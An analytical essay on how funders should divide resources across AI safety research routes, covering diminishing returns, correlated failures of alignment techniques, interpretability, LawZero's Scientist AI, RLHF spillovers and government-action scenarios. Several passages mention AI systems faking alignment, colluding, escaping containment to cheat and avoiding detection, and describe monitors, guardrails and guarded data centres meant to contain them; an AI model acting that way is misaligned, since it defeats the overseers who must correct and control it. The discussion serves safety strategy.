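Kitcher's other curve is S-shaped: progress is slow until a method has a critical mass of workers, then fast, then slow again near the ceiling. Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson expect this shape in research on existential risk, because a new field's problems are vague and tangled until somebody sorts them out. On such a curve, equal marginal returns can occur at the worst division. Suppose routes A and B both had S-shaped returns and a ceiling of 40%, and each needed all ten units to reach its ceiling. Marginal returns are equal at five units each, which gives a 36% chance of success, whereas putting all ten units on either route gives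 40%. Kitcher concluded that a community with only enough people to exhaust one method should put them all on the better one, while one that can exhaust both should divide its people between them.

Indivisible projects cause a similar problem. Suppose B is now a single laboratory with a 20% chance of success once built and none before. If it costs four units, the best plan is to build it and give A the other six, for a 42% chance of success. A funder who starts with everything in A and tests moving one unit at a time will never find this plan, because moving the first unit lowers A's chance of success without raising B's. The funder has to compare whole plans. The laboratory is worth building if it costs six units but, very narrowly, not if it costs seven.

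People are also harder to move than money. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, examines how hard it is in practice to move scientists from one method to another and concludes that planned training and recruitment matter. Suppose each unit is a research team and five of the ten teams can only work on B. The best available division is then five and five, at 39%, and the rule mainly helps decide whom to recruit next.

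Even among people who could switch, some are much better at one kind of work. When marginal returns are equal, an average team does as much good on A as on B, so a team that is twice as productive on one should work on that one. Personal fit therefore matters most when the field has divided its resources about right. Rozendal and colleagues similarly think that specialists should often stay where they are even when new resources belong elsewhere.

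### Dividing the work without a planner

A single foundation can assign seven researchers to A and three to B, but independent researchers choose for themselves. If they all join the most promising route, nobody works on B. Kitcher suggested that selfishness might help. Suppose everyone on a successful method has an equal chance of winning a prize. Crowding then lowers each person's odds, so some people move to the less popular method. Ten prize-seekers facing the curves for A and B would settle with six on A and four on B, which is nearly the best division.

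This works only if people know what everyone else is doing. *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (Muldoon and Weisberg, 2011) simulated 500 scientists choosing between an easier and a harder project, each rewarded for how much they added to their project's chance of success. When they could all see one another's choices, they divided sensibly between the projects. When they could see only half as far, most chose the easier project, and at less than about 30% of full vision nobody worked on the harder one. Each scientist saw few colleagues on the easier project and so overestimated how much one more would add. AI safety funders have a similar problem because published grants leave out most of what companies spend.

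Muldoon and Weisberg also let the scientists disagree about how difficult the projects were. In the main runs, this sent between 1% and 7% of them to the wrong project, which would make very little difference in the two-route example. But the disagreement reflects what the probabilities mean. Muldoon and Weisberg argue that a project's assumptions are either sound or faulty, so a 40% chance of success can only be a bet that somebody is willing to make. Two funders with the same evidence may therefore find that marginal returns are equal at quite different splits of resources.

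### The portfolio argument

Many people in AI safety favour a mixture of approaches because nobody knows what advanced AI will look like. Viktoriya Krakovna's *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (2017) gave an early version of this argument and sorted research by its assumptions. People who expect future systems to resemble present ones tend to run experiments, while people who don't are more inclined to work from theory or look for safer designs. Researchers also differ on whether to specify human values directly or have a system learn them, and on whether to assume one unified system or many separate modules.

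Krakovna considers a line of research worthwhile if it helps cover the range of reasonable assumptions. She defended MIRI's controversial theoretical work because no other group was exploring the same combination of assumptions. Under this approach, some of the research would turn out to be useless, but somebody would be more likely to be right.

Unlike an investor diversifying a portfolio, someone trying to prevent a catastrophe has no reason to accept a lower expected return in exchange for less variance. A 35% chance of success is better than a 34% chance, however many projects contribute to it. This is true even when a project's ceiling is uncertain. If A's ceiling were equally likely to be 80% or zero, A would be worth just as much to this funder as if its ceiling were known to be 40%.

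*The one charity theorem* applies the same reasoning to small donors. A donor whose gift is too small to change anyone's marginal return should give all of it to the charity where that return is highest, or to their best guess if they are unsure which charity that is. Exceptions include cases where returns are not smooth, such as when a gift completes a laboratory's budget. Large funders differ because their own spending lowers returns.

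Krakovna's argument survives the objection because it is about the chance of success and does not depend on variance. In the example, moving three units from A to B loses 4.5 points from A and gains 10.9 from B, so diversifying improves the expected result even for a funder who is not risk-averse. The improvement comes mainly from diminishing returns. A's last few units add so little that moving one of them to B would help even if B's ceiling were only 5%.

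But B is worth funding only if it could succeed in some cases where A fails. If B's successes overlap completely with A's, the funder should put all ten units into A for a 35% chance of success, since splitting them seven and three would yield only 30%. A funder who thinks complete overlap and full independence are equally likely should put eight units into A and two into B. Dropping B altogether makes sense only for a funder who is at least 77% sure of complete overlap. So a moderate suspicion that two routes would fail together is a reason to give the less promising one less, but not to abandon it.

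### Do safety techniques fail together?

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, by Leonard Dung and Florian Mai, shows how much can depend on whether safeguards fail independently. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together in one in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but in one in ten cases if they always fail in the same circumstances.

Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model using people's judgements, and AI feedback uses a model's judgements in their place. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor teaches a stronger model. In debate, two models argue in front of a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into parts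 for weaker systems, and the combined results train a stronger one. Scientist AI is LawZero's design for an AI that is not an agent. The table gives Dung and Mai's ratings, except for three they left as unclear.

| What might go wrong | Techniques prone to it |
|---|---|
| Developers refuse to accept the cost or lost performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
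| Models start pretending to be aligned early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Training on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave broadly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
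| Models generalise from alignment training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI |

The three techniques that fit most easily into current training (human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong) share five of the seven weaknesses, so combining them may add much less protection than it seems to. Debate and representation engineering share only one, dangerous generalisation, so Dung and Mai want far more research on whether developers can combine them. As far as they know, nobody has built debate into a leading model. They also conclude that funders should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails in the same circumstances as everything else. B in the example is such a technique, because its ceiling is half of A's but it is still worth three units.

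These ratings are exploratory, and at least one is doubtful. In their table, Dung and Mai rate iterated amplification as not prone to early pretence or collusion, but in their discussion they say it may be prone to both. If it is, it has four weaknesses instead of two and is no longer among the techniques with the fewest, such as Scientist AI. Techniques that share a weakness also won't necessarily fail together. Two techniques might both struggle with deceptive models but catch different ones. The comparison can suggest where failures are likely to overlap, but a funder can't use it to tell whether the overlap is closer to 20% or 80%, because Dung and Mai don't estimate any probabilities.

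Correlation could also get worse as AI systems take over safety research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that writes ten papers, each with evidence that its successor is not scheming. The papers share methods and assumptions, and their human reviewers share biases, so ten papers may provide little more evidence than one. Asking the agent to pick the few most important papers doesn't help much, since people then have to trust its choice. A funder who gets ten times as much automated research could therefore get much less than ten times as much evidence, unless some of the work starts from different assumptions.

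### Judging real research areas

No one has return curves for real research areas, so strategists fall back on ratings. In 2020 the AI researcher Andrew Critch scored ten areas out of ten for how much they would help prevent an existential catastrophe, and for how neglected they had been in 2015, were in 2020 and would be in 2030. By neglect he meant how far technical progress fell short of what he thought necessary. Five of the ten areas show the range:

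| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (methods for combining many people's preferences) | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations (theories of ideal agents) | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

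Robustness scored so low because companies need reliable products and will pay for this research anyway. Critch thought progress in robustness would mostly let them release systems sooner, without making the release any safer. He rated accountability and social choice highly because he expected governments to demand such things of AI companies. Governments can more easily turn a demand into law once researchers have shown companies can meet it.

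Multiplying an area's helpfulness by its neglect gives a rough proxy for marginal return. By that measure, interpretability ranks second of the ten areas in 2020, behind accountability, but only joint fifth in the 2030 forecast. Its rank falls because Critch expected other people to do the work, not because he expected it to become less helpful.

Critch called his scores entirely subjective and deliberately did not defer to other researchers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, later surveyed 53 specialists for *Expert Survey* (2025). Each rated some of 105 research areas for importance and tractability, and IAPS multiplied the two scores to rank the areas. Forecasting what AI systems will be able to do came first, and six of the top ten areas involved better tests for dangerous capabilities.

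The specialists rated eight other areas as highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. The laboratory problem may explain these ratings too. A low score at $10 million does not mean a low return at $200 million, and a few funders can now spend that much.

Interpretability has since grown enough for its own researchers to worry about how many resources it uses. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that devoting too many resources to it could leave AI systems less safe overall. They focus on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a model. One of its methods can take thousands of hours of processor time on a model with 9 billion parameters, and they consider that method intractable for far larger frontier models. Meanwhile, safety training and other safeguards on a model's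 behaviour might reduce risk sooner. Developers who insisted on complete understanding before releasing anything would also learn less from real use.

The case for continuing interpretability research is that looking inside a model can reveal things that watching its behaviour does not. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers gave models hidden bad behaviour that ordinary tests missed, and others detected it from the models' internal activity. Dung and Mai's ratings also support this, because representation engineering, their example of an interpretability method, shared few weaknesses with the other methods they rated. Interpretability might therefore deserve some money even if it is expensive and often fails. It is harder to say how much. Barez and colleagues advise investors to compare its marginal safety gain with that of other uses of the same resources before investing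 on a large scale, but they don't offer an estimate. They favour spreading investment across several fields.

### Scarce and abundant money

The size of the budget affects which mistakes do the most harm. In 80,000 Hours' *Effective altruism and the current funding situation* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill distinguished errors of commission, such as paying for weak or harmful projects, from errors of omission, where funders are too timid to use the opportunities they have. He wrote that errors of omission are less visible but just as real and possibly more likely. The argument has returned now that people in AI safety expect another surge of money. *Manifund Essay Prize* (Austin, 2026) invited proposals for handling the surge, and some people now argue that having so much money makes omission the larger danger.

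The two-route example supports them. The table compares the loss from ignoring B completely with the loss from spending one unit on something useless, assuming the funder divides the rest in the best way.

| Total units | Cost of ignoring B | Cost of wasting one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 points | 5.5 points |
| 10 | 6.4 points | 1.8 points |
| 20 | 10.2 points | 0.4 points |

A funder with three units should worry mostly about waste. If the funder has twenty, A is close to its maximum and wasting a unit hardly matters, but leaving out B gives up a fifth of the achievable chance of success.

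In the example, a bad grant only wastes money. Some grants also do harm, for instance by speeding up dangerous capabilities, and a funder's wealth doesn't reduce that harm. Expected money also may not arrive, as happened when FTX collapsed six months after MacAskill's essay appeared. A funder who has committed to many long projects because it expected more money may have to abandon the least familiar ones first.

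If omission is the larger error, funders need a way to find what they are leaving out. But their usual methods favour proposals that are easy to compare and defend in advance, so they often underrate routes that rest on unusual assumptions. In 2017, Krakovna mentioned a partial remedy, which is to screen proposals for quality and then use a lottery to choose among those that pass.

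## Can funding change which kind of system is built first?

Funders may be able to change which technologies arrive before a dangerous one, even if they doubt that anyone can stop it. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named this strategy differential technological development. It means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. Bostrom thought that someone would probably evade a ban on a commercially valuable technology, and that with something like a self-replicating weapon, one violation could be enough to cause a disaster. But people could still influence the order in which technologies arrive, for example by developing vaccines and protective equipment before anyone develops new biological weapons.

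In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that even if people eventually develop every important technology they can, it matters when they develop each one, who does so first and what else exists by then. He was replying to scientists who object that cutting research funds is futile because somebody else will do the work. Scientists often make this objection, though Bostrom noted that they rarely do so when offered more money.

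It is not certain that somebody will build frontier AI even if it is banned. Bostrom's pessimism about bans applied mainly to technologies that don't need rare materials or large factories. Frontier AI depends on specialised chips, so a ban might be easier to enforce than he expected, unless researchers find an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware.

The best order can also be hard to work out. In 2002, Bostrom wanted superintelligence early because he thought it would help people defend themselves against advanced nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to protect them from superintelligence. If nanotechnology carried a 5% risk of catastrophe and superintelligence a 30% risk, and safe superintelligence would remove the danger from nanotechnology, the total risk would be 30% with superintelligence first and 33.5% with nanotechnology first. (The numbers here and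 in later examples are invented.) But by 2014 Bostrom had strong reasons to think that superintelligence would become less risky over the decades, as people learned how to control it. If waiting cut its risk from 30% to 26%, the total risk with nanotechnology first would be 29.7%, slightly lower than with early superintelligence.

Waiting may be more dangerous than Bostrom assumed. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to his book, includes an argument from Kenzi Amodei based on the absence of visible alien civilisations. Something seems to stop civilisations from spreading through space, and it probably isn't runaway AI, because that would itself spread visibly. The main danger might therefore come before AI. Other members of the group replied that an AI could destroy its makers without spreading through space.

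### Copying a brain first

Bostrom's test case was whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run a working copy in software. Its builders would need to know how to model small parts of the brain, such as neurons, but not how thought works. Bostrom showed that believing AI is very hard to control, and that emulations would be easier, is not enough reason to fund emulation research.

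The advantages of emulations are uncertain. People have long experience of human minds, but not of minds that have been copied and then modified. Emulations would inherit human motives, including their flaws, only if the copies were very faithful. Progress might be slower after the first emulation than after the first human-level AI, which would leave more time to correct mistakes. Bostrom was also unsure about this, and the reading-group guide describes abrupt progress in emulation as a real possibility.

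Funding emulation research may also lead to "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's mechanisms but is not a copy of any person. Researchers may learn enough about the brain to build it long before anyone can copy a whole brain. Bostrom calls this "technology coupling", where developing one technology tends to bring about another. Neuromorphic AI would not have human motives by default, and its builders could put it together without understanding how it works. Bostrom expected it to be more dangerous, on average, than AI that engineers had designed from scratch, so a funder who backs emulation as the safest kind of system could end up with the most dangerous kind.

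Even if brain emulation came first, people could still build AI, which would ultimately be more powerful. Humanity would then face two risky transitions instead of one, though the second might be safer because emulations could help prepare for it. In Bostrom's example, emulations run 100,000 times faster than a human brain, and their developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival. The emulations could spend the equivalent of 50,000 years on the problem of controlling AI before the rival caught up.

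| What arrives first | Risk at that point | Risk from AI later | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI designed from scratch | 40% | None | 40% |
| Emulation | 10% | 20% | 28% |
| Neuromorphic AI | 60% | None | 60% |

With these invented figures, emulation is clearly the best system to build first. But a push for emulation reduces the total risk only if the push has less than a 37.5% chance of producing neuromorphic AI instead. If that chance is 20%, the push lowers the total risk from 40% to 34.4%.

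Bostrom thought promoting emulation made most sense for someone who was very pessimistic about controlling AI, was not too worried about neuromorphic AI or a second transition, and expected emulation and AI to become possible at about the same time. In 2014 he thought emulation was at least fifteen or twenty years away, so funding it would matter mainly if AI was slow to arrive.

AI development has not been slow. Google DeepMind's plan allows for something close to advanced AI by 2030, while Bostrom's earliest date for emulation falls between 2029 and 2034. If there is a 95% chance that ordinary AI will arrive before both emulation and neuromorphic AI, the 5.6-point benefit in the example falls to about 0.3 points.

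The objection about neuromorphic AI, however, has weakened. Bostrom was comparing it with AI that careful engineers would design and understand. The leading systems of 2026 are neural networks that their developers don't fully understand, so they already have the flaw that worried him. If ordinary AI were also 60% risky, the push would lower total risk by 25.6 points if it came in time. With the same 95% chance of being too late, the overall reduction would be only 1.3 points. Emulation research is therefore of little use unless something else, such as the worldwide halt MIRI proposes, delays AI for decades.

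### Making people smarter first

Enhancing human intelligence has the same problem with timing, and its advocates disagree about which methods would work. One is hopeful about reprogenetics, or choosing or changing the genes of future children. He thinks that within one generation it is very likely to be able to raise intelligence by two standard deviations (30 IQ points), and fairly likely by three to six. His main doubt is whether the effects of many helpful genes keep adding up or level off. Another advocate thinks such methods are quite likely to work within a couple of decades. But the children would then have to grow up, so if a method were ready in 2036, the first researchers to benefit would start work in the late 2050s.

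Enhancing adults would be much faster if anyone could do it. An advocate who once proposed editing the genes in adults' brains now calls his proposal very overoptimistic, because it would take major breakthroughs both in editing genes and in delivering the edits to brain cells. He still wants a huge project to attempt this but doubts that a small one could make progress, so a funder's first few million dollars may achieve almost nothing. Some enthusiasts for devices that connect brains to computers imagine gains of three or four standard deviations, but other supporters of enhancement doubt that the devices would do much.

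Bostrom thought that enhancing human intelligence would probably help, even though smarter people would also be better at building dangerous AI. He argued that controlling AI depends more on foresight and theoretical insight, and less on trial and error, than building it does. He also thought a smarter society might notice the danger sooner. The first argument is much weaker now, since most alignment research consists of experiments on real models. Enhanced researchers might still do better experiments, but their advantage would no longer be so clearly greater in safety work than in building AI.

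### An AI that only predicts

A funder who expects advanced AI soon could try to change the design of the AI itself. Most leading companies are building agents, systems that choose actions to achieve goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative called Scientist AI, which would produce theories to explain what it has observed and use them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true.

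Predictions can also influence the world, as when an election forecast changes how people vote. To prevent this, users could ask what would happen if the AI did not exist or had no effect. Bengio and colleagues suggest using the system to help human scientists, check the actions that agents propose, and work out how to build smarter AI safely.

Bengio founded LawZero in June 2025 to develop the idea. Its most substantial result so far is a mathematical argument for safety, set out in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026). The argument relies on two changes to how developers train AI.

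One approach is to rewrite the training data so that it separates facts from claims. For example, "The drug works" might become "the manufacturer said in 2024 that the drug works". The system then has to estimate whether the drug really works, as one possible explanation of why the manufacturer said so. This should teach it to explain what people say without learning to imitate them, including their goals and lies.

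The other change is that training must never reward a prediction for what happens after someone uses it. Developers must not even choose between two versions by comparing their real-world performance, because this could favour a version that makes its own predictions come true. Outside the predictor, ordinary code that people can inspect controls what happens to each answer. This code withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of harm too much.

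The main theorem limits the chance that training will produce a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

If all possible predictors were sorted into groups with similar training scores, R would be the largest share of dangerous ones in any group, before training favours some predictors over others. C is the most that training could multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny, because to cause a major disaster a predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect C to be small as well, because nothing in the training rewards such coordination. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. But if C were 100 million, the limit would be 10%.

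The theorem assumes a limit on C without proving one, so its relevance depends heavily on how real training behaves. It also leaves out honest mistakes, deliberate misuse and the safety of any agent built around the predictor. LawZero has specified what rewriting the data must achieve but hasn't yet given a complete method for doing it. Its *Research* page also lists an experiment in which existing language models could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity. This may help show whether models can tell that they are in training, but it doesn't test the new design. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

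### Money for LawZero

LawZero shows that funding can at least get an unusual design a serious trial. It started with about US$30 million and had raised more than US$35 million by August 2025, when it received a Gates Foundation grant, according to LawZero (2025). The chip company NVIDIA donated computing resources in July 2026. In September, Canada and Germany promised up to C$300 million, with C$150 million from Canada and €100 million from Germany, according to *Investing In Intelligence* (2026) by the law firm Gowling WLG. The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and a dedicated computing centre in Canada.

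Governments don't have to sell the result, but they have aims of their own. In LawZero's announcement (2026), Canadian and German ministers praised the project's safety and its value for jobs and "technological sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign AI. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* notes that LawZero chose to be a non-profit partly to insulate itself from market and government pressure. But the two governments are now by far its largest known funders, and they could lose patience if rivals' agents create jobs faster.

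The most obvious objection to Scientist AI is that agents are more useful, so companies will build them anyway. A customer who wants software written and tested overnight has little use for a system that only estimates probabilities. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that Bengio acknowledges most leading laboratories are still betting on agents because of the quick returns and lower costs. C$300 million in funding is unlikely to change that, and I don't expect a Scientist AI to be the first advanced AI.

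The guardrail avoids part of this objection because it can be useful even if everyone builds agents. It would estimate the chance that an agent's next action will cause harm and block the action if that chance is too high. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Bengio describes agents that escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection, so developers may well want such a tool. Used this way, Scientist AI would be closer to Bostrom's vaccine, a defence that has to be ready in time, and would not replace the dangerous technology.

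TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio as saying that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. LawZero's early work is therefore meant to persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the same scale as the leading models. A cheap guardrail could miss the most sophisticated plans, but one as capable as the agent might cost as much as a frontier model. Developers would also have to let the guardrail block their products.

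Scientist AI may have a coupling problem of its own. Anyone with a very accurate predictor could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve some goal and then carrying out that action. Bengio and colleagues say their guarantees don't rule this out. They would surround any such agent with safeguards, but a careless developer who obtained the predictor could leave them out.

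Bengio is trying to redirect people as well as money. In October 2026, he urged employees who prioritise safety to leave frontier AI companies. Some of them might speed up work on alternatives such as his, but the companies would lose some of the people most likely to make their agents safer. The overall effect therefore depends on how much those people could achieve by staying.

### Safety research that speeds up AI

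Funding can also accidentally change which kind of system is built first, when work on one route speeds up another. The best-known example of such a spillover is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers then train the original model to give answers that the second one scores highly. Safety researchers helped develop the method in 2017, partly to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down.

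RLHF turned out to be very good for business. In 2022, OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT, which also used RLHF, came out later that year. The July 2026 dataset of AI safety work contains 25 papers on RLHF from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025.

Critics think RLHF has done more harm than good. It helped turn a research curiosity into a mass product, which attracted investment and competitors and probably brought advanced AI closer, leaving researchers on every route less time. The safety benefit may also be smaller than it looks, because RLHF rewards a model for pleasing the people who judge it. Bengio and colleagues think this encourages flattery and could encourage hidden goals.

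Defenders reply that companies needed models that follow instructions and would soon have found RLHF or something similar. In their view, safety researchers brought ChatGPT forward by months at most, and gained early experience of aligning real systems and a basis for later techniques, such as training on AI feedback. ChatGPT also made politicians pay attention. Recorded grants for AI governance rose by nearly 80% in 2023, although they were already growing quickly.

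Defenders of safety researchers' work on RLHF mainly argue that companies would have developed it anyway, but this also weakens the case for the work. If companies would have developed RLHF six months later, the researchers deserve credit for only six months of its benefits and blame for only six months of its harms. Both sides probably overstate the work's effect. Nobody has shown convincingly whether that effect was good or bad overall, since that depends on what companies would have done instead.

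A funder can still compare a new project's gain and loss by measuring both in months. Suppose a project would advance research on supervising AI by ten months, and this research makes up a fifth of the remaining safety work. The project would then save about two months of safety work in total. It is worth doing if it brings advanced AI forward by one month, but not if it brings it forward by three. This estimate is rough because it assumes that safety work proceeds at a steady pace and that all of it is necessary. Small accelerations matter because they leave less time for every kind of safety research, while a project usually benefits only one kind.

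The months are hard to estimate, but it helps to ask whether a developer who cared only about profit would use the result, and whether that developer would soon have found it anyway. If the developer wouldn't use it, the spillover is probably small. If the developer would have found it within weeks, the project does little harm but also little good, and the money should go elsewhere. The worrying projects produce results that a developer would use eagerly but would not otherwise have found for years. Researchers can sometimes reduce the harm by testing on older models or by sharing results only with safety teams.

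Scientist AI could be one of these projects. Bengio and colleagues argue that its accuracy and safety come from the same constraints, and that both improve with more computing power. If they are right, developers would give up less by adopting it, but they would also have an excellent tool for capability research. LawZero would then need to decide who may use the system, preferably before it is working.

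## How should the odds of government action change the choice?

Most routes work better with more time, and how much time there is depends largely on political will. A funder can prepare for the amount of political will that seems likely, or try to increase it. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, compares five situations, from the most political will to the least. (Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research.)

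In Plan A, strong international cooperation gives people about ten years to invest in safety while AI advances slowly. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company uses its lead of two to nine months to work on misalignment, then quickly hands the work over to AI systems, even if the arrangement is makeshift. In Plan D, the company has little interest in safety, and a small team inside it does what it can with limited computing power. In Plan E, hardly anyone tries. Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. He still thinks people should mainly work on Plans C and D.

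### Preparing for a situation or making it likelier

Research that helps in only one situation lowers total risk by the chance of that situation multiplied by the risk it removes there. The last column of the table shows how much total risk would fall if research cut the risk in that row by 5 percentage points. The lead times for A to C and the risks for A and E are Greenblatt's, and the other figures are invented.

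| Situation | Lead time | Chance | Takeover risk | Contribution to total risk | Value of a 5-point cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: international cooperation | 10 years | 5% | 7% | 0.35 points | 0.25 points |
| B: US government acts | 1–3 years | 10% | 15% | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |
| C: leading company acts | 2–9 months | 20% | 25% | 5 points | 1 point |
| D: small team acts | Little or none | 40% | 45% | 18 points | 2 points |
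| E: almost nobody acts | Little or none | 25% | 75% | 18.75 points | 1.25 points |

The total risk is about 44%, and research aimed at Plan D does the most good. The last column overstates the benefit of research under Plans A and E. Under Plan A, many people would have ten years to do the work anyway, so a programme that starts now is unlikely to remove five of the seven points of risk. Under Plan E, hardly anyone would use the results, which is why Greenblatt would focus there on building political will. A company following Plan C could use the results more fully than a small team could. If the same research cut the risk under Plan C by 10 points, it would lower the total risk by 2 points, as much as under Plan D. Plans C and D are good targets because they are fairly likely and someone would use the work.

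Moving one percentage point of probability from E to A lowers total risk by 0.68 points, because it replaces a 75% risk with a 7% risk in one case out of a hundred. The research programme for D lowers total risk by 2 points, about as much as moving 3 points of probability from E to A. If $100 million would pay for either the research or a political campaign, the campaign is the better choice only if it could move more than about 3 points, and nobody has a good way to measure whether it could.

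Few campaigns would take the world straight from E to A. On the table's figures, moving one point of probability from E to D cuts total risk by 0.30 points, from D to C by 0.20, from C to B by 0.10 and from B to A by 0.08. Nearly three quarters of the benefit comes from the first two steps, which happen inside companies. A campaign for an international deal might therefore do most of its good by making a leading company more careful, even if no deal is reached.

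Alarm can also increase risk. Suppose a campaign about superintelligence moves three points of probability out of D. One point goes to A, but two go to E because some politicians conclude that their country has to win the race no matter what. Total risk then rises by 0.22 points.

This assumes that a few months of careful work would help a lot. Someone who thinks the risk is 95% in each of C, D and E would see no value in moving from D to C, only in much longer delays. People who disagree about whether political will or research is the bottleneck are therefore partly disagreeing about how hard alignment is.

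### A deal between the United States and China

*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, gives the most detailed account of what strong cooperation might look like. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, and Greenblatt is one of its six authors. *AI 2040* recommends its Plan A but does not predict that it will happen. Its other lettered plans differ somewhat from Greenblatt's: Plan B is to sabotage Chinese AI projects to gain time, Plan C is to spend some of the lead on safety, Plan D is to race, and Plan S is to shut AI development down.

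In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down. Neither trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, says the two governments first take joint control of the narrow supply chain for new AI chips. They then trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity use of large data centres, and move them to licensed sites that the other side can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of the chips. The monitoring equipment does not exist yet but might take only one or two years to develop.

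ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, a Japanese news report, gives the stages:

| Period | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | Companies stop developing new models but keep running existing ones |
| 2030 | Most other countries join |
| 2030–2035 | AI advances in steps to the level of top human experts |
| 2035–2039 | Governments hold it there while researchers finish the work on alignment |
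| From 2040 | Governments relax the limits, and superintelligence follows |

Plan A would give the present-systems route more time. During the 2030s, huge numbers of expert-level systems would work on alignment inside guarded data centres. People would not need to trust these systems fully, because other AI systems and human monitors would watch them and the data centres would be hard to escape. Alexander says these precautions would not contain a superintelligence, which is why the plan stops at expert level. AI would also make the economy grow extremely fast, and the US government would pay its citizens a share of the proceeds. This would give voters and businesses a reason to support the deal.

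The plan aims for about ten years, on the expectation that a much longer deal would fail. Arms-control agreements are the closest precedent. The START treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades before they lapsed in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. Each side might also hide 1.5% of its chips for a secret project, which the AI Futures Project calculates would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. As chips and algorithms improve, people may eventually be able to train dangerous systems on equipment too small for inspectors to find.

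### How likely is Plan A?

The authors have given low but somewhat different odds that Plan A happens. According to Timewell, a Japanese site, they put the chance at 3–15%, and the chance of Plan D, the race, at 25–50%. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo recorded in late July, give 5–20% for Plan A "or something like it". The two ranges are compatible because the second also includes outcomes similar to Plan A. Kokotajlo may also have changed his mind, since Lawfare introduced another interview by saying he had already altered his estimate.

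Whether Plan A has a 3% or a 15% chance of happening matters much more for some work than for other work. A study of how expert-level AI should divide up research tasks under Plan A is useful only if Plan A happens, so it is worth five times as much at 15% as at 3%. A campaign that makes Plan A one percentage point more likely is worth the same at either figure, though low odds are a reason to doubt that a campaign would succeed.

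Monitoring equipment for data centres is useful in both ways. Suppose a crisis creates a 10% chance of a deal in 2029, but half of those deals would fall through because inspectors had no reliable equipment. Having the equipment ready would then add 5 percentage points to the chance of Plan A, even if it changed nobody's mind about whether AI is dangerous. If the alternative was Plan D, total risk would fall by 1.9 percentage points, about as much as the research programme for D achieves.

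Alexander thinks real political change comes during crises and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready, which is an argument for preparing even if campaigns cannot create political will. Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, notes that the US government's response to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, would have sounded far-fetched a few months earlier. Political will can therefore change quickly, but a new model caused this change, so a funder can't infer from it how much campaigners could have achieved on their own.

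According to Zvi, Greenblatt thinks Plan A is unlikely but that pushing for something like it is worthwhile, mainly because a partial or badly executed version would still help. Strong mutual inspection would be useful even if nobody agreed on a ten-year timetable, and a poor agreement could grow into a better one. This is consistent with his earlier advice to concentrate on Plans C and D, since the field can put most of its effort there and still give the next grant to work on a deal.

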